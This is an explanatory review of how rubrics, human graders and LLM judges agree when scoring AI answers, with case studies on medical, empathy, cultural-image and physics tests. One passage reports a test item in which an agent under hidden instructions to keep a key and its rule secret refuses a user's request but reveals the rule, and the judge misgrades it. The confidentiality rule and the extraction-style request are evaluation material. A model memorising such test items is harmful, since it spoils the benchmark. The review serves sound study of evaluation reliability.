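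The criteria in RuVerBench are often harder to check because the evidence is scattered through long documents. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, collected 2,458 verdicts on research reports and records of coding agents' work. The coding records average 49,400 tokens (word fragments), about seven times as many as the reports. In one example, a user asks an agent to paste a secret key, but hidden instructions forbid the agent from revealing the key or mentioning that rule. The agent refuses but mentions the rule. The judge wrongly passed the agent on keeping its instructions hidden because the agent had kept the key secret.

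Professional annotators took a pilot test, and the best team for each domain then received further training. Those grading coding records had to understand Python, Linux and how agents use tools. Agreement between their verdicts and those of a separate internal group was 0.808, measured by kappa.

| Benchmark | Human graders | Training on the rubric or task | Kappa between humans |
|---|---|---|---|
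| HealthBench | Physicians | None mentioned | About 0.36 (calculated) |
| PanCanBench | Oncology fellows | None mentioned | 0.518 |
| BLUEX v2 | Expertise not stated | Not stated | 0.82 |
| ProfBench | Professionals in the subject | Tested on the task first | 0.912 |
| RuVerBench | Professional annotators, with technical knowledge for coding | Yes | 0.808 |

The trained or tested graders agreed more than the medical experts, but the criteria differed too. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of their original criteria because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Many BLUEX v2 criteria concern whether an answer contains a particular fact, while three language models classified about 70% of HealthBench's general criteria as normative rather than factual or procedural. We can't tell from the table how much of the difference in agreement comes from training.

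The best AI judges did about as well as humans on RuVerBench. Peng and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that are met and on criteria that are not. A judge that marked every coding criterion as met would be right 83% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 94.7% on research reports, compared with an average of 94.5% for the two human groups. On coding records, GPT-5.4 reached 89.4% and the humans 90.5%. The humans had an advantage here because the final labels came from settling their own disagreements.

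Checking several criteria at once can make judges less accurate. Every model tested did worse, often by more than ten points, when a single request contained four or five coding criteria.

### Consistent judges and shared errors

An AI judge can give nearly the same verdicts every time and still often disagree with experts. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-5 mini eight times on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench. Each prompt contained one answer and one criterion, with no graded examples. The model's verdicts agreed across runs on 97.2% of the criteria, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.581.

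On a subset of 367 criteria, GPT-5 mini disagreed with the experts on 27.5%, while humans without the relevant expertise disagreed on 36%. Because results vary so little between runs, most of the model's disagreements probably recur every time.

Some of the disagreements may be the fault of the criteria or the experts. Tkachenko and colleagues left ProfBench's chemistry tasks out of another experiment because they found vague criteria and inconsistent requirements for numerical precision. ProfBench's experts may have agreed so closely partly because they shared assumptions about how to handle such cases, and a judge would not know those assumptions from the wording alone.

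Repeated grading helps with random mistakes. In Peng and colleagues' tests, taking the majority verdict from three to five runs of the same model improved accuracy, especially on coding records, but further runs added very little.

Combining different judges is more promising. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, but requires three times as many judgments.

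Real judges often make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language models repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by the classifier Jev, and that more expensive models from the same companies repeated 94.8% of them. They also tested a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider. Language models repeated 86.5% of its most confident errors on graded scales, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent. On HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, the models repeated 44.4%, compared with 24.8% expected. No panel of judges was significantly more accurate than its best member.

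Peng and colleagues appeared at first to find the opposite. The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. They concluded that strong judges with similar accuracy are not interchangeable. GPT-5.4, for example, was strict on coding records and sometimes penalised an agent for ignoring a condition that did not apply.

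But these judges made few errors, so their errors would rarely overlap by chance. If overlap means the number of shared errors divided by the number made by either judge, independent errors at roughly these rates would overlap by only about 4% on reports and 7% on coding records. The real overlap is several times higher. Both studies therefore show that judges share more errors than chance would produce, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest more opportunity for one judge to correct another. Peng and colleagues used stronger models and had removed ambiguous criteria, whereas most of Rao and Callison-Burch's figures come from graded scales whose human raters may have followed unwritten conventions. A developer would have to test a particular panel against human verdicts to know whether it is worth the cost.

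Judges also differ in strictness, and which one is stricter can depend on the type of criterion. In *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria but stricter on the general ones, so no single correction would make their scores comparable.

### Unmet criteria as a diagnosis

A list of unmet criteria seems much more useful than a score because it shows what a reply left out, but like any analytic rubric, it doesn't show why. In the ibuprofen example, the reply didn't mention the risk to the kidneys or recommend asking a doctor or pharmacist. The model may have lacked information about the risk, or it may have had the information but produced a reply too short to include it. More medical training data might fix the first problem, and a different instruction about length might fix the second.

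Zhao and colleagues attribute the Claude models' low scores mainly to short answers that did not cover everything in the rubric. In another case, a model correctly described the phases of clinical trials without web search but left them out when search was available. A developer who looked only at the criteria the second answer missed might think the model knew nothing about trial phases.

Negative criteria come closer to diagnosing errors because each describes a specific one. For a question about confirming that cancer has spread, PanCanBench deducts 5 points if the answer wrongly says that imaging alone is enough. But physicians can only write such criteria for errors they expect. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, called the chemotherapy drug Abraxane a targeted therapy, which Zhao and colleagues cite as an error that rubrics tend to miss. Similarly, the ibuprofen reply warns about ibuprofen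 and then recommends it every day, but none of the five criteria records this contradiction.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a separate check for factual errors. A language model split each answer into individual claims, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked them using web search. A claim counted as false only if both models rejected it. OpenAI's o3 had the highest rubric score of all 22 models, at 82.3%, but made factual errors more often than the company's other models. The check only separates true claims from false ones and does not classify the errors by type.

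Graders also agree less often about unmet criteria than about criteria overall. Under the same assumptions as before, when one oncology fellow marked a PanCanBench criterion as unmet, the other agreed only about two-thirds of the time. For HealthBench's general criteria, the figure is about half. Such disagreements could cancel out in an average, but not when a developer reads the list of unmet criteria for a single answer.

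Another difficulty is that most criteria apply to only one question. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria, 35,028 (85%) were specific to one conversation. A model might omit kidney damage in one answer, liver damage in another and bleeding in a third. These would appear as three unrelated failures unless someone grouped them under a heading such as "omits a serious side effect".

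General criteria are easier to count. One criterion in *Health-SCORE*'s reusable list is whether an answer "includes unsafe, conflicting or potentially harmful advice". The ibuprofen reply would meet that criterion, and so would an answer that recommended ten times the correct dose of another drug. A developer could count harmful answers across thousands of questions, but would still have to read them to find out what kind of harm was most common.

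Another option is to label each criterion with a category that does not affect the score, such as factual accuracy, reasoning or safety, as Tkachenko and colleagues do. These categories describe what a criterion tests, so they do not distinguish between the ways an answer can fail it. An answer can fail a reasoning criterion because of a faulty inference, a wrong starting fact or a missing conclusion, and all three failures would go into the same category.

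Peng and colleagues studied mistakes by AI judges. They had already sorted their criteria into eight categories, such as numbers, logic and tool use, which showed where the judges were least accurate. But to find out what the judges were doing wrong, they had to read the mistaken verdicts and compare the judges' explanations with human ones. The two main problems were that judges accepted partial evidence as enough or added requirements that were not in the criterion.

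## Empathy and cultural accuracy judged by people without expert training

The doctors who graded medical answers often disagreed even though they knew the subject. Two other studies, one on empathy in conversations and the other on AI-generated images of culturally important objects, used graders who lacked the expertise or background knowledge behind the criteria. These studies help show how people grade without that knowledge. The Colorado mechanics test couldn't establish this because its untrained graders may all have known physics.

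### Empathy ratings from experts and crowd workers

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The supporters were all human, so the study is about lay graders in general, not graders of AI output.

The conversations came from four collections, 50 from each. Each collection has its own questions for graders. Empathetic Dialogues and EPITOME have three each, Perceived Empathy has nine and Lend an Ear has six, which makes 21 components. Graders answer on scales of three, five or seven points.

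Three of the paper's authors served as experts: two senior communications professors and a junior researcher who had spent over a year reviewing empathy frameworks. They received only a brief overview before starting. Crowd workers had already rated three of the collections for earlier studies, and Kumar and colleagues recruited 150 more workers for Lend an Ear. Each crowd rating is the average of 2 to 11 people's ratings, except in EPITOME, where one person rated each reply.

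The figures below are weighted kappas, which penalize disagreement in proportion to the square of the difference between two ratings. The experts' figure is the median kappa across the three possible pairs of experts. The crowd's figure is the kappa between its rating and the median of the experts' ratings.

| Component | Collection | Between experts | Crowd and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions (expresses warmth or concern) | EPITOME | 0.53 | 0.70 |
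| Relevance | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Explorations (asks about experiences and feelings) | EPITOME | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging Elaboration | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Interpretations (communicates understanding) | EPITOME | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Self-Oriented (shifts the focus to the supporter) | Lend an Ear | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Fluency | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Practical Advice | Perceived Empathy | 0.77 | 0.34 |
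| Motivation (effort put into the reply) | Perceived Empathy | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Emotional Support | Perceived Empathy | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Advice Giving (unsolicited) | Lend an Ear | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Validating Emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Understood | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Validated | Perceived Empathy | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Affirmed | Perceived Empathy | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Accepted | Perceived Empathy | 0.57 | 0.18 |
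| Empathy | Empathetic Dialogues | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Cared For | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Seen | Perceived Empathy | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Demonstrating Understanding (by paraphrasing) | Lend an Ear | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Dismissing Emotions | Lend an Ear | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The median is 0.58 for the experts and 0.33 for the crowd. Kumar and colleagues give the crowd's range as 0.1 to 0.63, but their figures for individual components range from 0.12 to 0.70. Their discussion also gives a median of 0.20.

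Agreement between the experts limits how closely anyone else can agree with them. On Interpretations, the experts' median kappa was 0.29, so a crowd worker who matched one expert perfectly would still often disagree with the others. On four components (Emotional Reactions, Relevance, Interpretations and Fluency), the crowd agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. This comparison slightly favors the crowd, because the median of three ratings is less erratic than a single expert's rating. On the other 17 components, the experts agreed more closely with one another than the crowd did with them, so closer agreement was possible.

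### What the crowd noticed and missed

The crowd did best on questions a grader could answer by pointing to something in the text, such as whether a reply expressed concern, stayed on topic, or asked a question. It did worst on whether a reply dismissed someone's emotions, showed understanding, or would make the person feel seen or cared for.

Perceived Empathy allows a fairer comparison because its questions are all about the same replies. Six of them ask how a reply would make the other person feel, and the crowd's kappa on these was between 0.14 and 0.20. The other three ask about emotional support, practical advice and effort, and the crowd's kappa on those was 0.33 or 0.34. The experts did well on both groups. But for eight of the nine questions, the experts' ratings on the other questions predicted more than 90% of the variation, so they may have been agreeing on one overall impression.

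Graders don't always agree, even when a criterion refers to something they can find in the text. Demonstrating Understanding is specifically about paraphrasing, which a grader can look for, yet the crowd's kappa was 0.14. In one conversation, experts considered a supporter's reply, "Yea, we all wish things were different", dismissive because it treats a personal problem as something everybody has. Of four crowd workers, one called it validating, one said it encouraged elaboration, one said it demonstrated understanding and one called it dismissive.

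In 48% of the conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

The crowd was also more generous, with higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowd workers gave supporters credit for good intentions. This alone would lower kappa, even if both groups put the replies in the same order. With squared penalties, weighted kappa works out as

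kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance₁ + variance₂ + (mean₁ − mean₂)²)

Suppose the crowd's ratings were always one standard deviation above the experts'. The correlation would be 1, but kappa would be 2/(1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67. Kappa would fall to 0.33 only if the gap were two standard deviations, so generosity probably explains only part of the disagreement. A constant gap would do little to distort a comparison of two AI systems, as long as the same people graded both. Mistaking dismissal for validation could distort it much more, especially if one system was dismissive more often.

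Agreement with experts may also be the wrong test for some of these questions. If the question is whether a reply made someone feel understood, that person's answer is at least as relevant as an expert's. The people who had described their problems also rated how understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen they felt, and their ratings agreed more with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues warn that the crowd and the people with the problems may both have been generous, and by the formula above, similar average ratings raise kappa.

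Kumar and colleagues also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts much more closely than the crowd did, with a median kappa of 0.60. But the model had more help, because its prompt contained a guide to empathic communication and three conversations with expert scores, while most crowd workers had only the questions or a few examples. Even so, the model's kappa was just 0.17 for Dismissing Emotions, its worst component and the one crowd workers found hardest.

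### One word in a rubric for sarees

Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked people what a good picture of an object from their own culture should show. They held workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in the UK, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. They turned the discussions into a list of yes-or-no criteria for each of six objects, and an image had to meet every criterion on the list to count as culturally appropriate.

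The researcher who had run the workshops on an object then graded 50 AI-generated images of it. A coauthor who had not met the participants graded the same images using the written criteria. Johnson and colleagues call the coauthor a non-expert, though a coauthor probably understood the project better than a hired grader would.

One of the objects was the Kasavu saree, an off-white garment from Kerala with a woven gold border. One criterion was that it "must not contain heavy embellishments". Workshop participants had accepted decorative patterns in the border but objected to extra decoration on the body. The non-expert didn't know this and thought the criterion ruled out any embellishment, so they would fail an image of a plain saree with a patterned border that the researcher would pass.

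The researcher and the non-expert agreed on this criterion for 58% of the 50 images, so they disagreed on 21. The researcher passed 44 images and failed 6. If the non-expert also failed those 6, as a stricter reading of the criterion implies, the non-expert failed 27 in total, and kappa would be about 0.21.

Yet the non-expert and the researcher agreed on the final label for 94% of the sarees, because most of the images failed on other criteria anyway. For example, only 12 showed the pleats and drape clearly enough for the researcher. The misreading therefore had little effect on the score but a large effect on the diagnosis. A developer using the non-expert's marks would conclude that over half of the images had too much decoration, while the researcher found this in 12%.

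High agreement on the final labels is also less impressive than it looks for the other objects. The last column below shows how often a second rater would have agreed with the researcher by failing every image without looking.

| Object | Researcher's pass rate | Agreement with the non-expert | Agreement if every image failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 64% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 88% | 92% |
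| Pallanguzhi (a board game) | 18% | 92% | 82% |
| Mridangam (a drum) | 10% | 94% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 94% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (a racing boat) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The guide cane is the only object for which a large share of the images passed, and it had by far the lowest agreement among graders. Better image models could make this disagreement more visible, because when an image has no obvious faults, its label depends on the criteria that graders interpret differently. GPT Image-1, the strongest of the five models in the study, already produced acceptable canes 90% of the time.

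One of those criteria was that a cane's body "must have sections that are a white color". The non-expert thought this meant at least two white sections, while the researcher had meant any white section. They agreed on 88% of the images. Changing the wording to "at least one section" would fix the ambiguity. The saree criterion needs a longer explanation, such as a note that patterns in the woven border are acceptable, perhaps with pictures of borderline cases.

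### Telling the causes of disagreement apart

A low agreement figure doesn't show why two people gave different marks. This table uses the guide cane to illustrate four possible causes, and its first two examples are invented.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing subject knowledge | The grader cannot tell a guide cane from a walking stick | A grader who knows canes |
| Missing practice | The grader passes a slightly bent handle early on and fails a similar one later | Grading sample images and comparing the results |
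| Vague criterion | "Sections" could mean one or several | Better wording |
| Real difference of judgement | Some blind participants accept red tape on a cane and others do not | A decision about whose view to use, or a score that shows both |

A mistake can have several causes at once. The saree criterion was vague, but the researcher could fill in the missing detail from memory. Someone from Kerala who had not attended the workshop might also have guessed correctly, so the non-expert's mistake may have come from both the vague wording and a lack of knowledge.

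The best evidence on rubric quality comes from an experiment in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) that changed the rubric but kept the same graders. Two experienced annotators chose the better of two AI answers for 100 questions, once with rubrics written by people and once with rubrics written by Gemini. Guessing would pick the better answer half the time.

| Grader | Human-written rubrics | Gemini-written rubrics |
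|---|---|---|
| People | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Human graders did 31 percentage points worse with the poor rubrics than with the good ones. Replacing these graders with Gemini lowered performance by only 9 points with the good rubrics and 7 with the poor ones. Experienced graders could not make up for a rubric with the wrong criteria.

The poor rubrics were often precise, so vague wording wasn't the main problem. In one example, a user asks for code that converts every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written rubric requires the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic. A model-written rubric assumes full coverage and requires particular software libraries that the user never mentioned. A grader who follows it will prefer an answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Zhang and colleagues deliberately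 chose difficult pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so poor rubrics may do less damage on ordinary answers.

Good graders can also reach very different scores when each writes their own reasonable rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) recruited three people with experience of grading business school cases. All three graded the same ten AI answers. For each one, they read the case and the instructor's solution, then wrote a rubric before seeing the answer. Only 46.7% of the pairs of scores for the same answer were within ten percentage points of each other, and one answer received scores from 0% to 100%.

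Lack of experience can't easily explain the spread in the graders' scores. When they later compared their own rubrics with automatically generated ones, they nearly always said that the two were closely aligned or that both were valid despite their differences, so they evidently accepted more than one reasonable way to grade a case. But the study doesn't show how much of the spread came from the rubrics and how much from applying them more or less strictly. Finding out would have required the graders to swap rubrics and grade the answers again.

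A shared rubric settles some differences of judgement in advance. Johnson and colleagues left the colour of the tape on a cane out of the rubric because participants couldn't agree about it. Workshop participants disagreed about whether the image was acceptable for 33% of the images, and for 63% of the Pallanguzhi images. Yet the two graders who used the Pallanguzhi rubric agreed on 92% of a different set of images. Their agreement shows that they applied the chosen criteria in similar ways, but people from Tamil Nadu may still disagree about what the game should look like.

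Some answers are hard for experts too. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares how subject experts, attentive non-experts, crowd workers and language models categorised the same texts. The experts agreed 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed with one another, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. Agreement fell similarly among the attentive non-experts and the models. Without the expert comparison, these texts would look like evidence against lay graders. The attentive non-experts were chosen for their care, whereas Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their own crowd workers may have put in less effort than the experts.

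The evidence on practice is weaker. EPITOME's crowd workers had more training than the experts, up to an hour with feedback on 100 ratings. Kumar and colleagues conclude that training did not close the gap, since the trained workers reached only 0.51 on Explorations while the experts reached 0.76. But there was no such gap on EPITOME's other two components. The trained workers also did better on Interpretations (0.37) than the Lend an Ear workers on the similar question about demonstrating understanding (0.14). Practice may have helped, or the task may have been easier, since EPITOME has a three-point scale and a median of 72 words per conversation, compared with five points and 385 words for Lend an Ear.

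### Changing only the grader

An experiment could separate knowledge from practice by giving the same rubric and AI answers to experts and lay graders, and training half of each group. A brief search found no experiment that varied training in this way.

A few studies have varied the graders' expertise, including the saree comparison and the comparison of experts and non-experts on ProfBench. The saree comparison involved very few graders, one of whom had written the rubric.

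*What Users Cannot See* (2026), the closest match for empathy, reports expert and lay ratings of emotional support written by language models. Both groups rated three qualities, Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. On 60 replies, two experts agreed at kappas of 0.80 for Soothe, 0.69 for Reframe and 0.40 for Endorse. Lay raters' agreement with the experts' average appears to be 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, respectively.

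On Soothe, the lay raters agreed with the experts much less closely than the experts agreed with each other. On Endorse, they agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so hiring more experts would probably not make those scores much more consistent. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the experts' kappa on Endorse runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

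## A relativity test taken by students and three language models

An error taxonomy is useful only if errors recur. A teacher who sees ten students make the same mistake for the same reason can name it, count it and plan a lesson around it, which isn't possible with ten unrelated mistakes. The same is true for developers who diagnose language models. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a physics test that 267 students had also taken, so the two groups can be compared.

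### Misconceptions or fragments

Physics education researchers have argued since the 1980s about why students' errors recur. Apart from air resistance, gravity is the only force on a ball thrown upward once it leaves the hand. Many students say instead that the hand gives the ball an upward force, which fades until it balances gravity at the top, and that gravity then overcomes it. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) uses the students' explanation to introduce the two sides of the dispute.

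On one side of the debate, Michael McCloskey argued that students arrive with a coherent theory of motion, much like that of medieval scientists, which competes with Newton's. If he is right, a student who believes that a moving object carries a force that gradually fades should make the same kind of mistake about pendulums, coins and rockets.

By contrast, diSessa argues that students have hundreds or thousands of small, loosely connected ideas, such as "more effort gives more result". They build an explanation from whichever ones a question brings to mind. The same student might use a fading force to explain the ball and a different idea to explain a rocket, without noticing any conflict.

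Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, accept that misconceptions produce systematic errors but dispute that the ideas behind them are simply wrong. In one problem they discuss, a small cart hangs from a string over the edge of a larger, accelerating cart without falling. A novice suggested that wind was holding it up by pushing on the cart at the other end of the string. An expert invoked the "pseudoforce" that appears in an accelerating frame of reference. Only the expert's answer works, but both began with the idea that something must balance the hanging cart's weight. A teacher who just labelled the novice's answer "invents a force" would miss that useful idea.

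The dispute matters for anyone building a taxonomy. Naming a student's stable misconception lets us predict how the student will answer other questions, but if the student put the answer together from fragments, the name describes that answer and may be of little use for predicting others.

There is evidence for both views. In *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019) analysed thousands of completed copies of the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), a 30-question multiple-choice test of mechanics. They linked wrong answers that tended to occur together and found 9 groups before teaching and 11 after it. Most groups matched misconceptions that the test's developers had used to write the wrong options. The rest linked questions that shared an introduction. *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force and Motion Conceptual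 Evaluation* (2020) reports that wrong answers on another mechanics test were mostly grouped by the test's blocks of related questions.

Students' errors therefore group across questions, but partly because the questions are similar, as the fragments view would also predict. Wells and colleagues say their data cannot show which view is right. The FCI's developers wrote it with misconceptions in mind, so students could only choose wrong answers that fitted those misconceptions.

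When students retake a test, their total scores can stay stable while many of their answers change. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) gave the FCI to 100 students twice within a week, with no mechanics teaching in between. The average score rose only from 46.9% to 48.5%, and students' two totals had a correlation of 0.89, but 31% of individual answers changed. Students repeated 82% of their right answers but only 57% of their wrong ones. The 57% is far more than the 20% expected from guessing among five options, but well below what would be expected if students firmly held a theory. In *The reliability of the force and motion conceptual evaluation*, Davenport (2008) tested students four weeks apart and also found stable results for groups but inconsistent results for individuals.

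### Thirty runs of each question

Tufino and colleagues used a test of 21 multiple-choice questions on classical relativity, which deals with how motion looks to moving observers. Many questions come with hand-drawn pictures. The University of Trento had developed the test but had not yet made it public, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each received every question 30 times, each time as a fresh request, which produced 1,890 responses in total. The prompt's instructions were to describe the picture, work through the physics and then choose a letter.

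| | Average accuracy | Items right in all 30 runs | Items right in under half the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 10 | 5 |

The students averaged 62%. The comparison between models is unfair to GPT-5.2, which ran with its reasoning mode off while the Gemini models ran with it on. Tufino and colleagues turned it off because they wanted to fix the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, and OpenAI allowed that only with reasoning off.

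They then coded every response, right or wrong, with three yes-or-no marks:

- The visual mark records whether the model described the picture correctly.
- The physics mark records whether it applied the right physics, even if to a misread picture.
- The coordination mark records whether the chosen letter followed from the reasoning.

In item 4, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes by on a boat. A drone flies straight across the river, and students have to say whether its speed is greater, smaller or the same for Alice as for Roberto. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, Alice sees the drone move across the river at 4 and, at right angles to that, backwards at 3. Its speed relative to her is therefore √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second. The drone is faster for Alice than for Roberto whatever the speeds of the drone and the boat. About 84% of students answered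 correctly.

GPT-5.2 got the question wrong in all 30 runs, each time answering that it was impossible to determine without the speeds. It described the drone as flying partly along the river. If that were true, the drone could look faster or slower to Alice depending on the speeds, and that answer would be correct. The coders therefore marked all 30 responses as visual errors with sound physics.

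Visual errors dominated in all three models. They accounted for every wrong answer from Gemini 3 Flash. Adding up the codes shows that all 72 of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers involved a misread picture, and 8 of them also involved a physics error. GPT-5.2's errors were more varied. About two-thirds of its 168 wrong answers came on items 4, 15, 16 and 20, where visual errors dominated, but its errors on items 1, 17 and 21 were mostly in the physics.

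Answers to item 1 were very sensitive to wording. The English translation originally used "comoving", which has a specialised meaning in Einstein's relativity, and GPT-5.2 was wrong in 97% of runs. When the researchers changed the word to "attached", it was wrong in 20%. Someone who saw only the first version might have concluded that the model did not understand reference frames. On the fragments view, we would expect a student's answers to depend on wording in the same way, although the cause in a model may be different.

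The researchers calibrated the coding together on some of the items but report no agreement figure. The "visual error" code covers many different mistakes, such as misjudging the path of a drone and misreading the surface of a liquid on a slope. The codes show the stage at which an answer went wrong, as the Colorado group's ACER framework does, but not whether the same wrong idea came up twice.

### Switching on reasoning

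A good category should also help developers choose a remedy. Tufino and colleagues tested this by rerunning GPT-5.2 with its reasoning set to medium and then to high. The table shows the model's accuracy on eight of the items.

| Item | Main type of error at first | Reasoning off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference frames) | Physics | 80% | 97% | 93% |
| 17 (pendulum in free fall) | Physics and coordination | 60% | 100% | 100% |
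| 21 (orbital motion) | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| 2 | Visual | 77% | 97% | 97% |
| 4 (drone and boat) | Visual | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15 (liquid on a smooth slope) | Visual | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| 16 (liquid on a rough slope) | Visual | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| 20 | Visual | 10% | 63% | 50% |

The average over all 21 items rose from 73% to 85% at medium and 86% at high. Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning fixes physics errors but does little for visual ones. The three physics items support the first claim, since all rose above 90%. Items 4 and 16 fit the second claim, but the other visual items do not. Items 15 and 20 each gained 53 percentage points at medium, as much as item 21, and item 15 improved further at high.

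They also suggest that too much reasoning can make a model worse, because the model scored higher on items 16 and 20 at medium reasoning than at high. Those differences were three and four runs out of 30, which chance could easily produce. Reasoning did seem to create some new errors. GPT-5.2 had always answered item 8 correctly, but its score fell to 80% at medium before recovering to 93%.

"Physics error" was therefore a useful label for deciding whether to pay for more reasoning, but "visual error" was too broad to predict the result. Splitting it into, for instance, wrong directions and misjudged perspectives might help, but coders would then have to agree on finer distinctions.

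### How concentrated the answers are

Tufino and colleagues argue that models err differently from students because a model keeps choosing the same wrong option, while students spread their errors over several. They tested this with Shannon entropy, which measures how spread out a set of answers is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that went to option i. If every answer is the same, H is 0. If answers are spread evenly over five options, H is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits.

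On item 15, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option E in 28 of 30 runs and the right option in the other 2:

H = −(28/30) log₂(28/30) − (2/30) log₂(2/30) = 0.09 + 0.26 = 0.35 bits

Twenty-one percent of the students chose the right answer, and 30% chose A, the most popular wrong answer. The entropy of the students' answers was between about 2.0 and 2.3 bits, depending on how the other 49% answered. Across the 21 items, all three models' answers were significantly more concentrated than the students' (p < 0.005).

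But the entropy calculation includes right answers. A model that is right in all 30 runs normally has an entropy of 0, the same as one that makes the same mistake 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash was right every time on 17 items, so its low entropy mostly reflects its accuracy, and we can infer very little from it about the model's errors.

The result is more mixed among wrong answers alone. GPT-5.2 made errors on 11 items, and on 8 of them all its wrong answers were the same. Students' wrong answers were often concentrated too, with about two-thirds of those who were wrong on the median item choosing the same distractor. On item 20, students' wrong answers were more concentrated than GPT-5.2's. Of the students who got it wrong, 89% chose A, while 14 of GPT-5.2's 27 wrong answers were B.

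The bigger difficulty is that 30 runs of one model are more like one student taking the test 30 times than like a class of 30, whose answers vary because the students differ. If ten students always choose A, ten always choose B and ten always choose C, the class has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but each student retested 30 times would have an entropy of 0.

Lasry and colleagues' retest data offer a better comparison, although they come from a different test. The model figures in the next table are calculated from the percentages that Tufino and colleagues published. They show the expected average result of picking one of a model's wrong answers and checking another run of the same question. Some are ranges because the published percentages cover only the most common wrong option for each item.

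| | Same wrong answer | Different wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students retested on the FCI | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–61% | 15–18% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49–50% | 16–17% | 34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12–15% | 15–18% | 71% |

GPT-5.2 repeated its wrong answers about as often as the students did, and the Gemini models repeated theirs less often. The comparison is rough because the students may have remembered some of their answers, the two tests differ in subject and difficulty, and a lower temperature would probably have made the models more consistent. Consistency also varied widely around the averages from item to item, and GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly consistent on items 4 and 15. Even so, these results are not evidence that models repeat their errors more than individual students do.

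Tufino and colleagues say that the errors of models and students come from "qualitatively different mechanisms". That may well be true, but the concentration of errors is poor evidence for it. The visual errors are better evidence, though incomplete, because the students gave only letter answers, so nobody coded their reasoning to see how many had misread the pictures.

Concentration within an item also can't show whether a model has anything like a misconception. Thirty runs of item 4 show that GPT-5.2 misreads one picture. To find out whether it misreads diagonal and perpendicular paths in general, researchers would have to give it ten different pictures of drones, boats and trains. In the FCI studies, researchers could look for groups across questions because thousands of students had each answered every question. They could do something similar with models by writing several versions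 of each question.

### Shared wrong answers

Models can also make the same errors as students or as each other. Tufino and colleagues list each model's most common wrong option on each item, which can be compared with the students'. In 20 cases, a model made at least one error on an item, and in 7 of them its most common wrong option was also the students'. A model choosing randomly among the wrong options would match a third of the time if there were three and a quarter of the time if there were four, so 7 out of 20 is roughly what chance would produce.

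Counting cases is fairer than counting individual runs, because runs of the same item are not independent and item 4 alone contributes 30 runs. The overlap looks even smaller when counted by run, since GPT-5.2 chose the students' most common wrong answer in at most 37 of its 168 wrong answers.

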